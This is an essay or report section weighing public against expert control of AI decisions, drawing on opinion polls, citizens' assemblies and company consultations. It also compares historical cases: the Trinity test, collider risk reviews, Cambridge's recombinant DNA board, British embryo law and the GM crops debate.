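The institute explained terms such as "superhuman AI" before asking about them. This helps people who don't know the terms, but the explanation came from an organisation with a cause. The poll is probably still right about the direction of opinion, since Pew, which doesn't campaign on AI, also found that more Americans feared too little regulation than too much. The exact size of the majority for a prohibition is much less certain.

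The institute also asked who should determine the course of advanced AI. International scientific organisations came first, with national government agencies very close behind, and respondents trusted AI companies much less. The poll therefore gives some support to leaving decisions to experts, provided they don't work for AI companies.

When the Wisconsin researchers asked more directly in 2020 whether people want a say, only 28% agreed that scientists should be able to do their research without consulting the public, while 65% agreed that the public should have a say in how society applies science and technology. In a 2023 article in The Conversation, members of the team saw in these figures "a hunger among the public for helping to shape our collective future".

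Their later results suggest a smaller appetite. Mackey, Villanueva and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Public Engagement with Scientists*, made 7,066 adults choose between two statements in the autumn of 2025. 49% chose the one that gave public opinion an important role in policy decisions about scientific issues. The other 51% thought it should not have such a role because "these issues are too complex for the average person to understand". Pew had found almost the same split a year earlier. It is easy to agree that the public should have a say when nobody mentions a reason against it, and the 2025 question supplied one. (A legislator who cited the 51% as grounds for ignoring public opinion would, of course, be following it.)

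Only 34% of the same people agreed that scientists know best what is good for the public, and only 29% agreed that science should set society's goals. Many Americans seem to doubt their own grasp of the science but don't want scientists to choose society's goals, which roughly matches the division of labour that Christiano recommends. When Eom and colleagues asked people how much of the future debate about AI policy should focus on science and how much on the public's values, the average answers were 57% for science and 42% for values.

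### How a crowd can be right

A poll can show what people want, but not whether they are right about a question of fact. Here Condorcet's theorem, which Estlund declined to rely on, is kinder to poorly informed people than one might expect. Suppose five experts vote on whether a new model could help someone attack a power grid. Each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A majority is right if three, four or five of them are, and the chance of that is

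10 × 0.8<sup>3</sup> × 0.2<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.8<sup>4</sup> × 0.2 + 0.8<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.94

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to pick which three or which four experts are right. Suppose that 1,001 citizens vote on the same question, and each is right only 55% of the time. The same calculation, with many more terms, gives their majority a better than 99% chance of being right, which is higher than the chance for the five experts.

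If each citizen is right 45% of the time, the majority in a large group has less than a 1% chance of being right, and adding more citizens lowers that chance further. Nobody knows whether citizens are right more or less than half the time about catastrophic AI risk, because the correct answers aren't known. The limited evidence on related questions isn't encouraging. In the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys, the public mostly expected less AI progress than experts did, and experts have often underestimated it themselves.

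Independence is an even bigger problem. Most citizens would learn about the model from the same news coverage. Suppose the coverage is right 70% of the time. When it is right, 64% of citizens get the answer right, and when it is wrong, only 34% do. The average citizen is still right

0.7 × 64% + 0.3 × 34% ≈ 55%

of the time, exactly as before. But the majority now almost always follows the coverage, so it is right about 70% of the time, whether a thousand people vote or a hundred million. For a legislator, where people got their information may therefore matter more than how many of them there are.

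The theorem also assumes that one of two options is correct. That assumption fits a question about what a model can do but not the choice between a richer decade and a safer one, so the theorem gives no reason to trust or distrust a majority on such choices.

### Different minds or better ones

Hélène Landemore, who wants a worldwide consultation on AI, bases her case for citizens' judgment less on their numbers than on differences in how they think. In her 2013 book *Democratic Reason*, she argues that a group that looks at a problem in varied ways can solve it better than a group of clever people who think alike. One of her examples is a dark bridge in New Haven, Connecticut, where muggers attacked pedestrians. Residents and officials first considered a police patrol, found faults in one another's suggestions, and ended up with solar-powered lights.

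Part of her argument draws on a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. Its problem-solvers are like walkers looking for the highest point of a hilly landscape in thick fog. Each walker has their own search method and stops when it leads no higher. The best walker gets higher than the others on average, but on some routes still stops on a minor hill. A group of only such walkers would stop there too. In a mixed group, another walker's method may find a way up, and the group goes on.

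Hong and Page assumed that no single problem solver always finds the best solution, and that wherever a group gets stuck, somebody in the population knows a way to improve. Under these and some further conditions, they concluded that a large enough random group would almost certainly outperform a group of the best individuals. Landemore adds that nobody can know in advance which ways of thinking a political problem will require. She thinks the safest course is to include everybody, or a random sample if including everybody is impractical.

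In 2014, Abigail Thompson, a mathematician at the University of California, Davis, gave a counterexample to the theorem as Hong and Page had stated it, and argued that the corrected version was trivial. Under its assumptions, the "best" group consists of copies of one person, while the random group is large enough to contain every method it needs, so it is unsurprising that the random group does better. Five leading AI researchers are not copies of one another, so the theorem can't show that diversity matters more than ability among real people.

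Her criticism removes the proof but not the ordinary observation that different people know different things. A nurse may know that her hospital still runs on software from 2009. That could matter a great deal to an estimate of what a hacker could do with a new model, and nobody in the laboratory may have thought of it. But variety doesn't help if nobody in the room can tell what the model does. The walkers also agree at once about who is standing higher, whereas people who discuss AI risk often can't tell which of two answers is better. The experts in the Delphi study were still far apart after two rounds of seeing one another's reasons. So Landemore's argument supports adding citizens to a panel of experts better than it supports replacing the panel.

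### Citizens who had time to think

Lippmann complained that citizens don't have time to study public questions. A citizens' assembly addresses this by paying a few of them to do so. In the spring of 2026, Snohomish County, Washington, held one on whether and how the county government should use AI. According to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), the organisers wrote to thousands of residents and, from those who replied, chose 29 who together resembled the county's population. They paid each participant $500 and provided childcare. The National Civic League had announced 40 participants in *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*.

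The 29 members of a county's civic assembly on AI worked for around 40 hours over three weekends, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. They heard from law professors, AI company leaders and a former prime minister of Norway, discussed the county's existing AI tools in small groups, and acted out scenes such as a heart attack victim arguing with an automated emergency line. Thirty-five recommendations reached the required 80% in an anonymous vote, including that humans should always make final decisions and that the county should set up an oversight board of independent technical experts, community members and county employees. A proposal to use AI as a tool for employees rather than to replace whole departments got 79%, which was one vote short if all 29 voted.

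Some of this is decent evidence of competence. One group wanted the county to stop using any AI system with an error rate above 15%, and others argued for closer to 5%. They were discussing how bad a mistake would be, the problem Rudner set for scientists, and they didn't need a computer science degree to do it. A software engineer who had arrived as an enthusiast said he now thought more about fairness, while a woman who had hoped to stop everything came to see that AI could be useful for translation. But these are people's own accounts of how they changed, and nobody has shown that their recommendations were better than what a committee of officials would have written.

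A Swiss assembly reached similar conclusions. *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, a report by the EPFL AI Center at a technical university in Lausanne, describes how 40 citizens of French-speaking Switzerland agreed on 20 proposals about privacy, transparency and human control. The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses for recruitment. The resemblance suggests that citizens who study the subject don't reach wild or random conclusions, but it may also show that organisers in both countries gave them similar things to read.

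AI companies have run larger exercises. In 2022 Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries online to discuss harassment in virtual reality. Two more of these Community Forums, in 2023 and 2024, dealt with generative AI and had more than 1,000 participants each, Landemore writes. Participants are surveyed, receive balanced information, talk in small groups, put questions to experts, and are then surveyed again. In the 2023 forum, which covered Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, majorities accepted chatbots that behave like people, as long as users know they are talking to a chatbot.

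Anthropic's 2023 experiment, Collective Constitutional AI, involved less discussion. About 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot through a website where they could not reply to one another. Researchers trained a model on the results, and in some areas it gave less biased answers than the standard model. The experiment shows that members of the public can write rules a company can use, but Anthropic didn't test whether they can judge the risk of a catastrophe.

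OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme, also from 2023, paid ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to develop ways of consulting the public. It was a test of methods rather than a consultation. Landemore, who advised the programme, complains that it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could support. In 2025, the company surveyed about 1,000 people around the world and changed some of its written rules for how its models should behave.

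### Competence without much influence

For their size, these exercises had little effect on decisions. *Democratic AI is Possible* reports that Anthropic used one clause from the Americans' rules to train a model it released to the public. A small internal team, with advice from some outside experts, wrote the new constitution for Claude that the company published in January 2026. Rose, who worked on the Community Forums at Meta, calls them one of the most ambitious programmes of their kind at any private company, but he names no decision they changed.

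Public bodies have made more promises. Snohomish County's council members said they would consider turning the recommendations into law. More than 900 people used Engaged California, a platform run by the state government, to draw up a recovery plan after the 2025 Los Angeles wildfires. *Can California's new online platform help rebuild democracy?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), an opinion piece apparently by someone involved, claims that the plan is "visibly shaping decisions", such as putting power lines underground. The platform moved on to the economic effects of AI in May 2026, with video discussions among a random sample of residents planned for June.

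A public forum can show that citizens are competent even if it has no influence, and an influential one can still produce a foolish policy. It would therefore be unfair to conclude from the companies' neglect of the results that the public had nothing useful to say, and wrong to treat a well-run forum as proof that the public influences decisions.

None of these processes asked whether anyone should build more powerful AI. Meta asked how chatbots should behave, Anthropic asked which rules its model should follow, and California asked what the government should do about the economic consequences. Even in Snohomish, where the county's own use of AI was formally up for discussion, participants discovered on the first weekend that it already had a list of AI tools. One asked why they were there if the county was already using them. When some participants wanted to discuss the environmental cost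 of data centres, the facilitators steered them back to what the county controls, and they had to write that part in their own time. The organisers had a reasonable motive, since a county council can't do much about the wider industry. As a result, though, the largest question about AI has gone mostly to pollsters, who give people a few minutes to answer, while assemblies with 40 hours have discussed emails and error rates. A citizens' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, considered a similarly large question about genetic research in the 1970s, so this one isn't obviously beyond such a group.

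### A scale for handing over power

*Democratic AI is Possible* proposes the Democracy Levels, a scale for how much power an organisation has given up. The idea comes from the levels of automation for self-driving cars, in which control passes in stages from the driver to the machine. The table applies the scale to a company's rules on how its AI may try to persuade people.

| Level | Who makes the rules on persuasion |
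|---|---|
| 0 | The company alone |
| 1 | The company, after a public process has given it recommendations to interpret as it likes |
| 2 | A public process writes complete rules, which take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them by a procedure fixed in advance |
| 3 | A public process writes rules that the company can't veto, as long as they are feasible |
| 4 | As at level 3, and the process starts automatically when a set condition arises, such as the planned release of a new model |
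| 5 | Democratic bodies also decide when and how to hold such processes |

The Snohomish assembly and the company exercises reached level 1 at most on this scale. An organisation can be at different levels for different decisions, and a higher level isn't always better. If the participants are uninformed or unrepresentative, or if a lobby can dominate the process, a binding result commits everyone to a bad decision. The framework therefore also covers the quality of the process, the organisation's ability to bind itself, and public trust in the result.

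The scale helps to counter vague talk of "democratising AI", because a company that claims to listen has to say who can overrule whom. But it measures power only within a given subject. A company could reach level 3 on its chatbot's tone of voice and stay at level 0 on whether to build superintelligence, even though the second decision is more important. Several of the scale's authors worked at Meta or at organisations that run or promote such processes, which may help to explain their optimism that companies will choose to move up the scale.

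### Landemore's plan

In her August 2026 essay, Landemore proposes a three-tier consultation because she fears there may be no time for a slow one. In the first tier, AI companies would use their own models to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want AI to do for them, "if anything", what it should never be allowed to do, and who should govern it. Models would turn the answers into a draft constitution for AI within months, and could show where regions differ instead of averaging their answers. In the second tier, people would discuss the draft online, with AI systems as facilitators. The third would consist of local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, and a global assembly that could approve, amend or replace the earlier texts.

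The questions suit the public well because they are mostly about aims. The scale is also plausible, since Anthropic used an AI interviewer in 2025 to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week. The third tier has a partial precedent in the 2021–22 Conference on the Future of Europe, which combined four panels of 200 randomly selected citizens with a website that had five million visitors. Fortune (2023) cites the conference in support of an earlier proposal for a global assembly.

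Landemore admits that chatbot users aren't a fair sample of humanity, and that the people with most reason to object to AI may be the least likely to use it. She answers that early democratic constitutions excluded women and that later generations corrected this. In the United States that took 131 years, from 1789 to 1920, and women had to fight for it. Her plan is designed for a shortage of time, so this precedent offers little reassurance. She also cites The Economist's comparison of 25 AI models with the World Values Survey, a poll of people in 88 countries. The models' apparent values were often more extreme than the average person's, and in some cases more secular or individualist than those of any society in the survey. A model that summarises a farmer's answer may therefore lose what was distinctive about it.

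Her first tier also does nothing to inform the people it consults. They would answer a chatbot much as they answer a pollster, without hearing from experts or from anyone who disagreed, so their answers could depend just as heavily on how the questions are worded. She expects the later tiers to correct this if time allows. If it doesn't, decisions would rest on the least informed version of public opinion.

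Company control is a more serious problem. The firms would choose the wording, run the interviews and write the summary, and one of the questions is who should govern the firms. A company could bias the results in its favor without falsifying anything, for example by asking about cures for cancer before asking about risk, or by letting its model describe regulation as "delay". Landemore hopes that having several models check one another would leave a record of their disagreements, but she concedes that a few laboratories would still control all of them. She wants the United Nations to convene the final assembly so that companies don't end up owning a process they began.

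The result also wouldn't bind anyone. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments face some consequences for ignoring. That puts it at level 1 on the Democracy Levels scale, and a company that disliked the public's answer could carry on as before.

Some of this can be fixed. An independent body could write the questions, add a random sample of people who don't use chatbots, and publish the raw answers so that others could check the summary. Governments could also begin with national assemblies, which don't depend on the companies. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends a permanent one for Britain. Before a company builds a system, a permanent assembly could consider whether the system should be built.

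## Expert and public control of earlier technologies

Experts and the public have shared control of earlier alarming technologies in very different proportions. In 1945 physicists judged in secret that an atomic bomb would not set fire to the atmosphere. In 1976 a group of local residents, including a nun and a former mayor, considered whether Harvard could safely splice genes. Nobody has yet let a citizens' assembly decide whether a company may build an AI system.

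### The atmosphere in 1945

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that the heat of an atomic explosion might start nuclear reactions in the air that would spread around the world. Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the bomb project. Hans Bethe found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations and later said, according to Nautilus, that he hadn't believed in the danger "from the first minute".

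Compton seems to have set a limit all the same. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported him as saying that he would have stopped the test if the calculated chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that it was slightly below. The British physicist Adrian Kent writes in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) that he can't see how anyone could have calculated such a figure. He asked Bethe, who replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. But Compton never corrected Buck, so Kent infers that three in a million really was about the highest risk Compton would accept.

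That limit was a judgement about the war as much as about physics. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the remark in Buck's article that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. Germany had surrendered by the time of the Trinity test, which weakened the case for taking any such risk.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the physics in 1946, a year after the test, although Häggström tells the story as though their report came first. They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen nuclei would add to hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation, and assumed the most dangerous value for any quantity they were unsure of. The losses always exceeded the gains, though by a factor of only about 1.6 at temperatures that no bomb of the time could produce. They still called further work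 "highly desirable" in the copy that Los Alamos National Laboratory has released, because the argument was complicated and lacked good experimental support. They also warned that a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might have catastrophic effects worldwide.

The public had no part in any of this. The report stayed secret until 1973, and few people outside the project had heard of the fear before Buck's article.

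The physicists were right that the bomb wouldn't ignite the atmosphere, but the government failed to protect the people who lived near the test site in New Mexico. The army evacuated nobody and told newspapers that an ammunition store had blown up, while radioactive dust fell on ranches and into the cisterns that families drank from. Congress didn't extend its compensation scheme to them until 2025. A public hearing was hardly possible in wartime and wouldn't have improved the calculations, but local ranchers would probably have used one to ask about radioactive dust.

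### Who sets the limit for a collider

Kent was mainly interested in a later experiment, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory. In 1999, shortly before it started up, some people feared that its collisions might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical speck of matter that would turn everything it touched into more of itself and eventually consume the Earth. Brookhaven's director asked four physicists to examine the danger. They found strong theoretical reasons to dismiss it. They also pointed out that the Moon has survived 4.5 billion years of cosmic ray collisions, which should have made strangelets if RHIC could.

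The Moon's survival shows only that the risk is below some ceiling, and the height of the ceiling depends on further assumptions. Under their more cautious ones, the four physicists could rule out only a risk greater than about 1 in 10,000 over the ten years RHIC was due to run. They described this as "a comfortable margin of error". A separate group put the ceiling at 2 in 100 million and concluded that it would be safe to run the machine for 500 million years. That is 50 million runs of ten years each, so their ceiling allows a chance of destroying the Earth in that time of

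1 − (1 − 2 × 10<sup>−8</sup>)<sup>50,000,000</sup> ≈ 0.63

These were capable physicists who made an elementary mistake about risk, in papers meant to reassure the public.

After Kent complained, the Brookhaven four withdrew their reassuring descriptions and wrote that they did not try to decide what level of risk was acceptable. But as Kent understands it, the government had already approved the experiments based partly on the first version, and in April 2003 Brookhaven's website was still directing readers to it.

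Kent didn't think that RHIC was dangerous. If current theory is correct, he wrote, the true risk is exactly zero. He objected that the acceptable risk depended on the personal standards of whichever scientists a laboratory chose to consult. For comparison he took British rules on nuclear waste, which he read as not accepting more than a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing about five people. The same caution applied to the six billion people then alive gives a limit of

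10<sup>−6</sup> × 5/6,000,000,000 ≈ 10<sup>−15</sup> a year

and counting future generations would lower it to 10<sup>−22</sup>. He admitted that this leaves out the benefits of research, and that many thoughtful people prefer a looser standard, such as a risk smaller than that of a large asteroid strike. He wanted people to settle the limit before an experiment, with advice from experts who had no stake in it. The American judge Richard Posner had a similar complaint about the reviewers' interests. As *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008) recounts, he proposed a federal board with the power to forbid research that put human survival at undue risk. Congress never created one.

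There is a difficulty with any limit as low as Kent's. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in 2010 that a safety argument may itself be wrong, because of a bad theory, a bad model or a slip in the arithmetic. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is one chance in 1,000 that its argument is flawed, and in that case the chance of a catastrophe is one in 10,000. The overall chance is then

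0.999 × 10<sup>−9</sup> + 0.001 × 10<sup>−4</sup> ≈ 10<sup>−7</sup>

or about a hundred times what the report claims. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. So no single argument can show that a risk is below 10<sup>−15</sup>, unless its authors are almost inhumanly reliable.

Physicists from Los Alamos made this kind of mistake in 1954, when they tested a hydrogen bomb in a test called Castle Bravo. They expected it to release the energy of about six million tonnes of TNT because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react. The lithium did react, and the explosion was two and a half times as large as they had predicted. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

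RHIC started up in 2000 and the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, in 2008. Opponents could write to newspapers and go to court, where they lost. The colliders have taught physicists a great deal, and hardly any physicist thinks either was ever a danger. If they had been delayed until the public agreed on a limit, physicists would have learned less and the delay would very probably have saved nobody. The same procedure would still be a poor one for a technology that posed real risks.

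### Asilomar and the Cambridge review board

Biologists who worked on recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms, themselves warned about its risks. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes how Paul Berg and other leading researchers asked colleagues in July 1974 to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria antibiotic resistance they didn't already have, and the other joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. Other laboratories generally complied, though nobody could force them to.

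In February 1975 some 150 people met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, to discuss what to do next. Most were scientists, though 16 journalists also came. Cobb (2025) writes in *Money and murder* that the researchers were excited about making drugs such as insulin and terrified of creating a disease by accident, though they knew very little about how likely that was. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions that grew stricter as the possible danger increased. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into guidelines for the research it funded.

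Scientists often hold Asilomar up as a model. *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) argues that its real legacy is the idea that scientists should govern themselves, and *The Insights of Radical Science in the CRISPR Gene-Editing Era* (Botelho, 2019) notes that scholars of science have long criticised it as insular. The article in The Conversation argues that wider participation would have put cost and access on the agenda, and might have kept today's sickle-cell treatments affordable. It seems unlikely that a meeting in 1975 could have held down the price of a treatment half a century later. The meeting's neglect of deliberate misuse was a more serious gap, since the Soviet Union was then secretly expanding its work on biological weapons.

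The public became involved because Harvard wanted to build a laboratory. On 8 June 1976 a local weekly, the Boston Phoenix, ran a cover story headed "BIOHAZARDS AT HARVARD". The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* describes the hearing that Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for 23 June, the day the NIH released its guidelines. Schoolchildren opened the hearing by singing "This Land Is Your Land", and then professors and deans testified.

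Biologists had thought of the danger as one for humanity in general or for laboratory workers, but Vellucci raised the risk to people living nearby. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) recounts that Vellucci asked the dean of Harvard's school of public health how he would feel if the work were going on in Brookline, where the dean lived. The dean conceded that he would sympathise with the mayor. Massachusetts towns also had old powers to stop "causes of sickness", so the council could act without waiting for the federal government. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the council voted 5–4 on 7 July for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that the NIH thought needed its two most secure kinds of laboratory, P3 and P4. It later extended the moratorium by three months.

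The council also asked for a review board, and the city manager, James Sullivan, had to choose its members. He explained his choice in a letter to the councillors (City of Cambridge, 1976). He had considered a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but thought the two sides would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He also rejected a panel of biologists. The matter had come before the city because scientists disagreed, so it would be very hard to find any who hadn't already made up their minds, and some had an interest in the research. Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts*, written by left-wing critics of the research, said a biologist could gain publications, a better job and the esteem of colleagues from the work, while the neighbours got mainly the risk.

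Sullivan's letter names nine people for the board. The health commissioner was to chair it, and the others included a nun who worked at a Catholic hospital, a public health nurse, an infectious disease doctor, a businessman who had been mayor, and a structural engineer, William LeMessurier. (Two years later, LeMessurier learned that a strong storm could topple a New York skyscraper he had engineered, and welders repaired it at night while the public heard nothing of the real danger.) The board was not a random sample of the city, as a citizens' assembly would be, but Cambridge Day reports that no member had experience of biological research.

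The board could hire consultants, demand laboratory plans and see reports from the safety committees of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Its members met twice a week for four months and ran the proceedings somewhat like a jury trial, with arguments from both sides. They heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, about two and a half times as long as the Snohomish assembly spent on AI.

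Sullivan had asked the board only whether research in P3 laboratories might harm public health in the city, not whether anyone should be altering genes at all. This was largely a question of fact, the kind that Christiano would leave to experts. The board was able to answer it because witnesses attacked one another's claims in front of it, and because it could start from the NIH guidelines instead of writing its own. Its members also had months to ask about anything they didn't understand.

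In December 1976 they unanimously recommended allowing the research under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. According to Cambridge Day, the research's supporters had both the data and the more polished argument. The polish is a reason for some caution, since laypeople may find it hard to tell a good case from a well-rehearsed one.

The council adopted almost all the recommendations when it passed the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977). Laboratories had to write a safety manual and train their staff. P3 experiments had to use bacteria weakened so that they could hardly survive outside the laboratory. Laboratories also had to test new organisms for resistance to common antibiotics, try to detect any living in their workers' intestines, and report unusual illnesses to the city. Each institution's safety committee had to include at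 least one person from outside the institution. A new city committee would review every proposal and inspect the laboratories. The city could fine an offender $200 a day or close the laboratory, and it banned any experiment that needed stronger containment than P3.

Vellucci still wanted a complete ban. When his amendment failed on 7 February 1977, he joined the other eight councillors in voting for the rules but filed an affidavit to record his opposition, Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research*. Another councillor, Barbara Ackerman, thought a ban would be useless. She said scientists who couldn't work in their laboratories would "do it in their basements in Belmont", the next town.

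The delay held up some experiments for about seven months, and the rules still excluded others. In 1978 the Harvard biologist Walter Gilbert took his work on the human insulin gene to a military laboratory in England, because American rules required a higher level of containment than Cambridge, Massachusetts, allowed. Genentech, a Californian company, was the first to produce human insulin in bacteria.

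Although the Cambridge ordinance was the most restrictive in the United States, it anchored biotechnology companies in the city, according to Feldman and Lowe's *Consensus from Controversy* (2008). Scheffler's explanation, in MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025), is that a bank lending money for a factory wants to know that the factory will still be legal in ten years, and clear local rules gave it that assurance. Other towns copied the ordinance. In 1981 the council extended its rules, mainly to cover private firms, and The Harvard Crimson reported that officials at one of these firms, Biogen, had said they would be happy to follow the NIH guidelines. When the city later left the rules out of its published bylaws by mistake, Biogen reminded it to put them back.

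The ordinance was not responsible for the whole industry, since Harvard and MIT would have attracted companies anyway, and some firms in California at first looked for places with fewer rules. But its history is evidence against the claim that public control must stifle a technology.

Today the decision looks good. Researchers learned that the common laboratory bacteria were less dangerous than people had feared, and most of the worry faded within a few years. The city's committee still exists as the Cambridge Biosafety Committee (City of Cambridge, 2022). The Harvard geneticist George Church, a young researcher there in the 1970s, told the Crimson that the fear was both overblown and not great enough, because nearly everyone thought about accidents and ignored bioterrorism. The citizens missed that risk because the experts who testified to them had missed it.

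### Embryos and Parliament

Research on human embryos was harder to settle with evidence. After the birth of the first "test-tube baby" in 1978, the British government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to advise on fertility treatment and embryo research. Its members included doctors, scientists, lawyers, social workers and a theologian. In 1984 most of the sixteen members recommended allowing licensed research on embryos up to 14 days after fertilisation. Three opposed any embryo research, and four others opposed creating embryos for research.

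Biologists could tell the committee that the first trace of the spinal cord appears at about 15 days, and that an embryo can no longer split into twins after that. These facts made 14 days a sensible limit on embryo research, but they were no reason for someone who believed that life is sacred from fertilisation to accept any research before then. The committee proposed the limit as a compromise, and Parliament had to decide whether to accept it.

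In 1985 British members of Parliament voted by 238 to 66 for a bill that would have stopped research on human embryos, but its opponents kept it from becoming law. Scientists and patients then began to campaign for the research. In 1990, when the parties let their members vote freely, the House of Commons supported it by 364 to 193. Parliament also set up a licensing authority whose chair could not be a doctor or an embryo researcher.

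The same system dealt with mitochondrial donation. Mitochondria supply a cell with energy, and children get them from their mothers. If a woman's mitochondria are faulty, doctors can move the nucleus of her egg into a donor's egg, so the child inherits a tiny amount of DNA from a third person. In 2012 the authority began a public consultation with workshops, a representative survey and open meetings, while a panel of scientists reviewed the safety evidence. People who chose to fill in an open questionnaire were more hostile to the technique than people the organisers had recruited. In February 2015 the Commons approved it by 382 to 128 and the Lords by 280 to 48.

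The scientists had told Parliament that they had no evidence mitochondrial donation was unsafe, but they had not said it was certainly safe. Legislators accepted the remaining doubt on behalf of children who couldn't consent. In July 2025, doctors in Newcastle reported the births of eight healthy babies. This is a good start, but there are far too few children, and it is too soon, to judge the long-term effects. In the United States, Congress has prevented the regulator from considering a trial of the technique since late 2015.

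A later exercise suggests why people affected by a technology should take part in these discussions. Wellcome Connecting Science (2023) describes a four-day citizens' jury of people with experience of serious genetic disease, who discussed editing the genes of embryos. Many didn't want to stop the science but wanted researchers to work openly, and some thought of editing as treatment. Such a jury can't speak for everyone, since people with other experiences might well have described editing differently.

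British public control of embryo research also has drawbacks. Many researchers now want a limit of 28 days so that they can study early development and miscarriage. If they are right about the benefits, Parliament's current limit is holding back useful medicine. Those who think embryos are people have had to put up with the research since 1990. But both sides know that Parliament made the rule, and they can try to change it.

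### The crops Britain didn't grow

The British government also tried to involve the public in its decision on genetically modified (GM) crops, with less success. In the summer of 2003 it paid for a national debate called *GM Nation?*, which included more than 600 local meetings. About 37,000 people returned questionnaires, and over half did not want GM crops in Britain under any circumstances.

Most of these people had chosen to take part, so they were likely to feel strongly. The organisers therefore also recruited 77 people with no particular interest in the subject, who discussed it in small groups and then read about it on their own. They were less hostile at the start. As they learned more, they became readier to accept some benefits, such as medical ones, but also more worried about the risks, and the sceptics didn't become supporters in the way many scientists might have hoped.

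The debate ended before the best evidence on how GM crops affect the countryside was available. That October, government-funded scientists published the results of trials on real farms. Fields of GM beet and oilseed rape, which farmers could spray with stronger weedkillers, had fewer of the weeds and seeds that insects and birds feed on. GM maize fields had more of them than ordinary maize fields. The public was therefore partly right to worry about wildlife, but the effect depended on the crop, which people could not have learned by arguing for or against GM in general.

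In March 2004 the British government agreed to let farmers grow one kind of genetically modified (GM) maize, under conditions. Bayer, which owned the maize, dropped it within weeks because it thought the conditions made the crop uneconomic. British farmers still don't grow GM crops commercially.

Many scientists think that this has been a harmful mistake. In the Sainsbury Laboratory's *Independent report to government on GM*, advisers led by the plant scientist David Baulcombe endorsed the opinion of 29 European scientific bodies that there is "no rational basis" for such strict rules. Baulcombe considers the technology as safe as ordinary breeding. American farmers have grown GM crops since 1996, and a large review by the US National Academies in 2016 found no evidence that eating them had harmed anyone. British potato growers spray their fields repeatedly against blight, although scientists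 in Norwich have bred GM potatoes that resist it. The harm may be worse in poorer countries. In 2024 a court in the Philippines stopped farmers from growing Golden Rice, a GM variety meant to prevent blindness and death from a lack of vitamin A.

Brian Wynne had pointed out that opponents of genetically modified crops cared about more than safety. In evidence to Parliament reported by the STEPS Centre, Wynne and Andrew Stirling defended precaution when the dangers are too uncertain to calculate. Stirling also wanted an accountable debate about other ways to improve farming.

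Public opposition probably did block a useful technology, but how much Britain lost is hard to estimate. A government review in 2003 expected only limited economic benefits from the GM crops then available. Supermarkets and European rules had also kept the crops out, so the *GM Nation?* debate was at most one cause. The decision was also reversible, and in 2023 Parliament relaxed the rules in England for some gene-edited plants.

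The Cambridge board and Parliament were each considering a specific proposal and knew that their answer would count. The people at the 2003 meetings were discussing an entire technology, and nobody had promised to do what they said. This may partly explain why they mostly expressed a general attitude, while the Cambridge board wrote a rule about antibiotic resistance.

### What five cases can't prove about AI

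These five cases can't show whether experts or the public make better decisions. All are famous, and all come from Britain, the United States or a European laboratory. Adding leaded petrol and asbestos would make experts and companies look much worse, while adding vaccines that people refused would make the public look worse. Nobody can know what rules a board of biologists would have written in 1977, and they might have been much the same.

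The sample also excludes any catastrophe that would have left nobody to record it, such as the Trinity test igniting the atmosphere. The fact that everyone survived these cases is therefore weak evidence of how large the risks were.

AI also differs from the earlier technologies in ways that matter for control. The table gives a rough comparison.

| Technology | Who controlled the work | How far the feared harm could spread | Time taken over the decision |
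|---|---|---|---|
| First atomic bomb | US government | Everyone | Three years of secret work |
| Recombinant DNA in Cambridge | Universities, later companies | The city first, perhaps much further | About seven months |
| Colliders | Publicly funded laboratories | Everyone | Months of review |
| Embryo research in Britain | Universities and clinics | Patients, their children and the embryos | Six years from report to law |
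| GM crops in Britain | Mostly companies | Farmland and food | Several years |
| Most capable AI systems | Mostly companies | Possibly everyone | Often months between models |

Historians such as Luis Campos, introduced in Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI*, see lessons for AI in the Cambridge hearing. But Cambridge could inspect every relevant laboratory within its borders, and its rules worked because the most likely victims lived nearby. If a city banned training powerful AI models, a company could train them elsewhere and sell them to the city's residents over the internet. Ackerman's point about basements in Belmont is much stronger for software, although the largest models need data centres too large to hide in a basement.

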